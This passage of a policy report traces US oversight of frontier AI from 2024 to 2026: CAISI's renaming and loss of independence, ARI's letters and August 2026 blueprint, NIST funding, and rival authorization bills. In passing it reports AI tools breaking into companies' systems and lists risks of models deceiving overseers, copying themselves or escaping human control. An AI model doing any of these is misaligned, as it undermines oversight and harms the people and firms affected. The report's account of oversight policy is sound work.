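Public information became even scarcer that summer. In June, Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a report from unnamed sources that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of leading models. By November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had started asking why in August.

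In June, Trump also signed an executive order on frontier AI that gave intelligence officials a central role in testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the order sets up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation objected that this would leave nobody outside the process able to catch mistakes. The government asks developers of models that meet the standard for access up to 30 days before they give the models to their first outside partners. Participation is voluntary.

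The administration settled the details of the tests in early August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. A White House official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework by 10 September.

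CAISI kept a role in this system but was renamed again. On 29 September, Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By mid-October the office was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

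In 2025 ARI had wanted the institute's findings to reach Kratsios's office directly, but having its staff report to that office is a much closer relationship. Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others thought the move could bring the center more influence and money. The center lacked a permanent leader. It had fired one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months, ABC News reported.

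### ARI's letter of May 2026

ARI had asked for a stronger and more open system before most of these changes. Carson wrote to Trump on 11 May 2026, six days after CAISI announced its new agreements and while the June order was still being prepared. He praised the administration's reported plan to screen frontier models before release (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). He also argued that Claude Mythos, a new Anthropic model, had made voluntary oversight inadequate, and called for "structured pre-deployment assurance" instead.

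This time ARI did discuss the testing agreements. Carson took them as a sign that the industry itself no longer thought national security should depend on developers' discretion. That is a generous interpretation, because a company might also sign a voluntary agreement hoping to avoid a compulsory one.

Carson proposed reviewing developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year, or frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue. Small developers would be exempt. He preferred to select companies rather than models because a model's abilities increasingly depend on the software and computing power around it, so a threshold based on the model alone would soon be out of date. The reviews would cover hacking, the only risk covered by the June order, as well as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons,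 and perhaps risks such as models deceiving their overseers or copying themselves.

To give the reviews some force, Carson suggested requiring companies to pass one before they could win federal contracts. A developer that did not want government business could still release models without passing a review. He also wanted to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report on weapons and hacking risks, which would restore part of the mandatory reporting that Trump ended when he revoked Biden's order. For the longer term, he asked for an enforcement office within the Commerce Department that could fine companies.

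CAISI would have at least an advisory role, supplying test methods and technical support until Congress created a dedicated agency. Carson also asked for a public catalogue of methods and findings, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous details, and for audits by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programs for Congress. Under his proposal, officials could not review a company's model while their agency was in a legal or contract dispute with that company. Because unauthorized users had reportedly gained access to Mythos, he wanted companies to report serious incidents even if they had not released the model involved.

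Carson warned that the next administration could easily reverse an executive order, and urged Trump to work with Congress to put the whole system into law.

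## Requests to Congress for a statute and money, and what Congress did

By the time Carson urged Trump to work with Congress, ARI had spent two years lobbying Congress for a statute and money.

### The 2024 letters

The requests for money came before those for a statute. In April 2024, ARI and four other groups, including the trade association BSA and the Center for AI Safety, led a letter asking Congress to grant NIST's full request for AI work in fiscal 2025. More than 80 organizations signed it. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request* (2024) reproduces the letter's announcement.

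On 29 July 2024, ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, led a letter asking the Senate Commerce and House Science committees to authorize AISI. They argued that many businesses saw the benefits of AI but were holding back because of its risks. They said these businesses would be reassured by voluntary standards, which companies and government could write together at AISI. In their view, the standards would matter most to firms outside the technology industry, which could not develop their own tests.

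As evidence, the letter cited a survey in which 52% of small businesses named data privacy as a barrier to adopting AI and 50% named uncertainty over regulation. These figures support NIST's general work on standards better than they support AISI's tests for hacking and biological weapons, since few small businesses were worried about those risks. The argument still attracted a broad coalition of signatories, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir, the National Retail Federation, the Free Software Foundation and several groups concerned with catastrophic risk.

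ARI and ITI asked Congress again in October, with more than 60 signatories. In ARI's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, Carson called authorization "the single most important AI policy lawmakers can pass" that year. It looked achievable because the Senate Commerce Committee had already approved the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) and the House Science Committee had approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497), both with bipartisan support. But both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. AISI therefore entered the Trump administration without a statute, despite support from much of the industry it tested.

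### The request for $47.7 million

On 15 May 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and 23 other organizations wrote to the leaders of the Senate Appropriations Committee and its subcommittee for commerce, justice and science to request an additional $47.7 million for NIST to spend on AI research, standards and testing. They sent the same request to the corresponding House leaders that day, in a letter that Public Knowledge (2025) published.

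NIST had requested that figure for fiscal 2025 in March 2024, under the Biden administration. The coalition reused it because NIST had not yet submitted a detailed budget for fiscal 2026, so the coalition was asking Congress to grant a request that the current administration had not made. Trump proposed cutting NIST's budget by $325 million, according to MeriTalk. The coalition did not mention this more pressing threat in its letters, which avoided an open dispute with the White House. It objected instead to an earlier cut of more than 10%, which Congress had made in fiscal 2024 and extended through fiscal 2025.

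The $47.7 million was for NIST's AI work in general. The coalition noted that NIST could spend up to $10 million a year on AISI, but did not ask Congress to raise that limit. Congress could have granted the full amount without AISI getting any more money.

Anthropic was the only leading AI developer to sign. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon did not, though all four had supported authorization the previous July. They may have been less willing to oppose the new administration, or less interested in a budget request than in a statute. The coalition still had some political range. It included the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, as well as consumer and civil rights groups.

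The May letters did not ask for a statute. ARI still wanted one, as its February statement and Carson's June call for "authority" show, but there is little evidence that it lobbied for a particular authorization bill in 2025. Legis1 mentions AI-related appropriations among the subjects of ARI's earlier lobbying reports, but no bill to authorize the institute. This is only weak evidence that ARI did not lobby for one, because a general entry on AI policy could cover such a bill. ARI also had less to lobby for than in 2024, since the main Senate bill did not return until February 2026.

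### What Congress provided

Congress rejected the cut. A House subcommittee proposed $1.28 billion for NIST, nearly $123 million more than the year before, and in January 2026 the House and Senate agreed on $1.85 billion. MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* compares this with $1.16 billion in fiscal 2025 and notes that ARI had led a letter supporting more money for NIST.

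Most of that increase had little to do with AI. AIP's *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026) notes that NIST's budget has recently included a large amount of earmarks, which are sums that legislators direct to particular projects, usually in their own states or districts. Strategic Partnerships' account of the fiscal 2026 agreement lists a cancer center in Kansas, a research building in Kentucky and a health science complex in Maine. Congress had left earmarks out of the fiscal 2025 budget, so their return made NIST's growth look much larger than it was.

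Earmarks appear to account for around nine-tenths of the growth in NIST's main research account in fiscal 2026. Federal Budget IQ puts the account at $1.2 billion and reports an increase of $392 million, which must be for this account alone because NIST's total rose by nearly $700 million. A summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats of the next year's House bill gives $725 million for research outside earmarked projects, a reduction of $119 million. This implies that ordinary research received about $844 million in fiscal 2026, up from roughly $810 million the year before.

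Congress did not raise CAISI's share. It had allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute in fiscal 2024, carried that limit into fiscal 2025, and set the same limit for fiscal 2026. After inflation, the fiscal 2026 limit was lower than the one in place when the institute was starting.

The $55 million minimum for NIST's wider AI work is harder to judge. MacKenzie made the result sound worse than it was by reporting "up to" $55 million. But Congress meant the money for "ongoing" research and measurement, so the minimum does not show that Congress granted the additional $47.7 million.

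For fiscal 2027, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other signatories asked House appropriators on 21 April to maintain and increase funding for both NIST and CAISI. This time they named CAISI as a recipient, but gave no figure. They also tied the request to the administration's AI Action Plan, which did not exist when the 2025 letters were written. Neither Anthropic nor any other leading AI developer signed.

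The House committee, by contrast, approved a bill on 13 May that cut funding for federal science agencies, though by less than Trump had requested, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026). The bill included the $119 million cut to NIST's research money.

### The authorization bills of 2026

Several members of Congress tried again in 2026 to pass a law authorizing the office. They disagreed about how much it should do and how much it would cost.

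| Proposal | CAISI's duties | Money for CAISI | ARI's position | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Voluntary standards, benchmarks and evaluations | No figure in the sponsors' summary | Endorsed | Reintroduced in the Senate, February 2026 |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Voluntary standards and testing | $10 million | Praised, but wanted mandatory testing | Introduced in the House |
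| Great American AI Act | Evaluations, standards and licensing of private auditors | $100 million a year for three years, plus fees | Opposed because it would override state laws | Discussion draft, June 2026; part of it became the FRONTIER Act |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Security evaluations, voluntary agreements and standards | $20 million a year for six years | Unclear | Approved by the House Science Committee |

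Senators Todd Young (R-Indiana) and Maria Cantwell (D-Washington) sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act. The Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) presents the reintroduced bill as consistent with Trump's AI Action Plan and with the "pro-innovation rebranding" of CAISI. The bill would create testbeds at the national laboratories, where companies could evaluate their systems. Carson endorsed it in the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), praising NIST's standards and the testbeds but not mentioning CAISI by name.

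The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) was much more ambitious. Obernolte wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and they released a 269-page draft on 4 June. Large developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and submit to audits by private firms. CAISI would license the auditors, review their findings and refer problems to the attorney general. It could charge auditors and large developers fees to cover its costs.

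This was closer to what Carson had requested in May than any of the voluntary bills, and it offered ten times CAISI's existing budget. ARI opposed it anyway, because for three years it would block state laws that specifically regulated how companies develop AI models. Carson called this a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and argued that states had protected the public while Congress stalled. ARI had already begun advertising against such a ban in Trahan's home state.

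In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed from the draft. It would set a uniform national standard for transparency, audits and reporting, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, a month later, one of the sponsors, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on keeping AI systems contained.

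The AI Security and Innovation Act, also from Obernolte, deals only with the office. It would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

### Would a statute make the office stronger?

A law could secure CAISI's existence and still leave it too small. During the committee's debate, Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the office needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want the question to endanger the bill. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Kratsios had also told lawmakers that the office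 would benefit from more resources. When the Software & Information Industry Association endorsed the Senate bill, it said that Britain's institute had ten times CAISI's staff and funding.

Appropriators could depart from the $20 million, but a low figure in the statute would give them a reason to keep the budget low. The limits on hiring would affect CAISI more directly. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would let CAISI hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president's salary. CAISI could hire other staff under the usual rules, but it would find it harder to compete with AI companies for them. Obernolte proposed removing the 15-person cap and withdrew that amendment too.

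The bill would give CAISI some of what ARI had wanted in March 2025. The office would evaluate foreign models and compare them with American ones, and it could send its findings directly to the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It would also take part in White House discussions of AI policy. But its director would decide whether to publish evaluations, so the statute would not prevent another order like the one reported in 2026 to stop publishing them. The law would also expire after five years, so it would not make the office permanent.

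A more basic disagreement is over whether testing should remain voluntary. The bill gives CAISI no power to regulate. It also bars federal, state and local governments from using information a company gives CAISI to regulate that company's related activities. This could make companies more willing to share unreleased models and admit weaknesses. But if CAISI found something dangerous, other agencies might be unable to use that information to require a fix.

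In 2024 Carson promoted voluntary standards and testing as a way for the United States to lead on AI. He later came to think that voluntary testing was not enough, and wanted the standards and testing to be the groundwork for binding rules. MacKenzie's *Representatives Lieu, Obernolte Introduce AI Bill* quotes his response to the American Leadership in AI Act, which Obernolte sponsored with the California Democrat Ted Lieu. Carson called the bill "thoughtful" but argued that any national framework would have to begin with "mandatory testing and evaluation".

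### ARI's blueprint of August 2026

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) released its plan for those rules on 10 August, after security incidents involving AI at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, Rocco quotes Carson comparing AI companies with carmakers, banks and drug companies, all of which already follow federal rules.

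Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a plan that would cover only developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure computing effort, and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. In May, Carson had avoided thresholds based on the model alone. The plan adds one but acknowledges that a regulator would have to revise the computing threshold as developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing power, and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

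Each company would publish a safety framework covering five areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- hacking
- the automation of AI research
- large-scale manipulation
- loss of human control

Several states already required companies to publish such frameworks, but ARI objected that a company could satisfy these requirements with a weak one. Under ARI's plan, the federal government would set minimum standards and update them regularly, and no update could reduce the level of safety. The plan would cover models that a company used only internally as well as those it released.

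Government examiners would check whether a company was following its framework and whether the framework met the federal standards. Private firms might later help check compliance with the frameworks, if enough competent firms existed. The government would always judge the frameworks themselves, because that involves deciding how much safety the public is owed. ARI took the idea of permanent examination teams from the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

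The government could also order a company to stop developing or using a dangerous model. The order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of ongoing or imminent severe harm. ARI complained that the Trump administration was already preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria", so the proposal was partly meant to set rules for power the government was already using.

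Companies would report to the government every quarter on how far they had automated their own AI research, including how much computing power they devoted to autonomous work and how much of its output humans checked. They would have four business days to report any major change. ARI wanted these reports because rapid automation could make models improve faster than the government could revise its standards.

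CAISI would have a modest role, supplying technical analysis for the standards and helping define which models count as frontier models. The regulator might be the Commerce Department or several agencies, and ARI did not name CAISI as the examiner. This could protect CAISI's working relationship with companies, since a different body would impose the penalties. But the office ARI had spent 2025 defending would no longer be at the center of federal oversight.

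The plan's main weakness is practical. ARI called for dedicated funding and special hiring powers but did not estimate the cost, and Congress was then allowing CAISI no more than $10 million a year. ARI itself doubted that the government could examine every company continuously as the industry grew. It proposed bringing in private firms, but acknowledged that no healthy market for them existed and that one might never emerge.

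ARI took a middle position on state laws. Complying with a federal rule would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. States could still adopt stricter laws. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

Congress had moved closer to this position by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. One was Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which still had no binding federal safety standards and no longer had Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.

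The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, is the closest to ARI's blueprint. It would set federal safety standards and place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. It would also give CAISI far more power than ARI had proposed, including the power to make companies limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow. Most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after passage. As of 4 December, none of the three proposals had become law.
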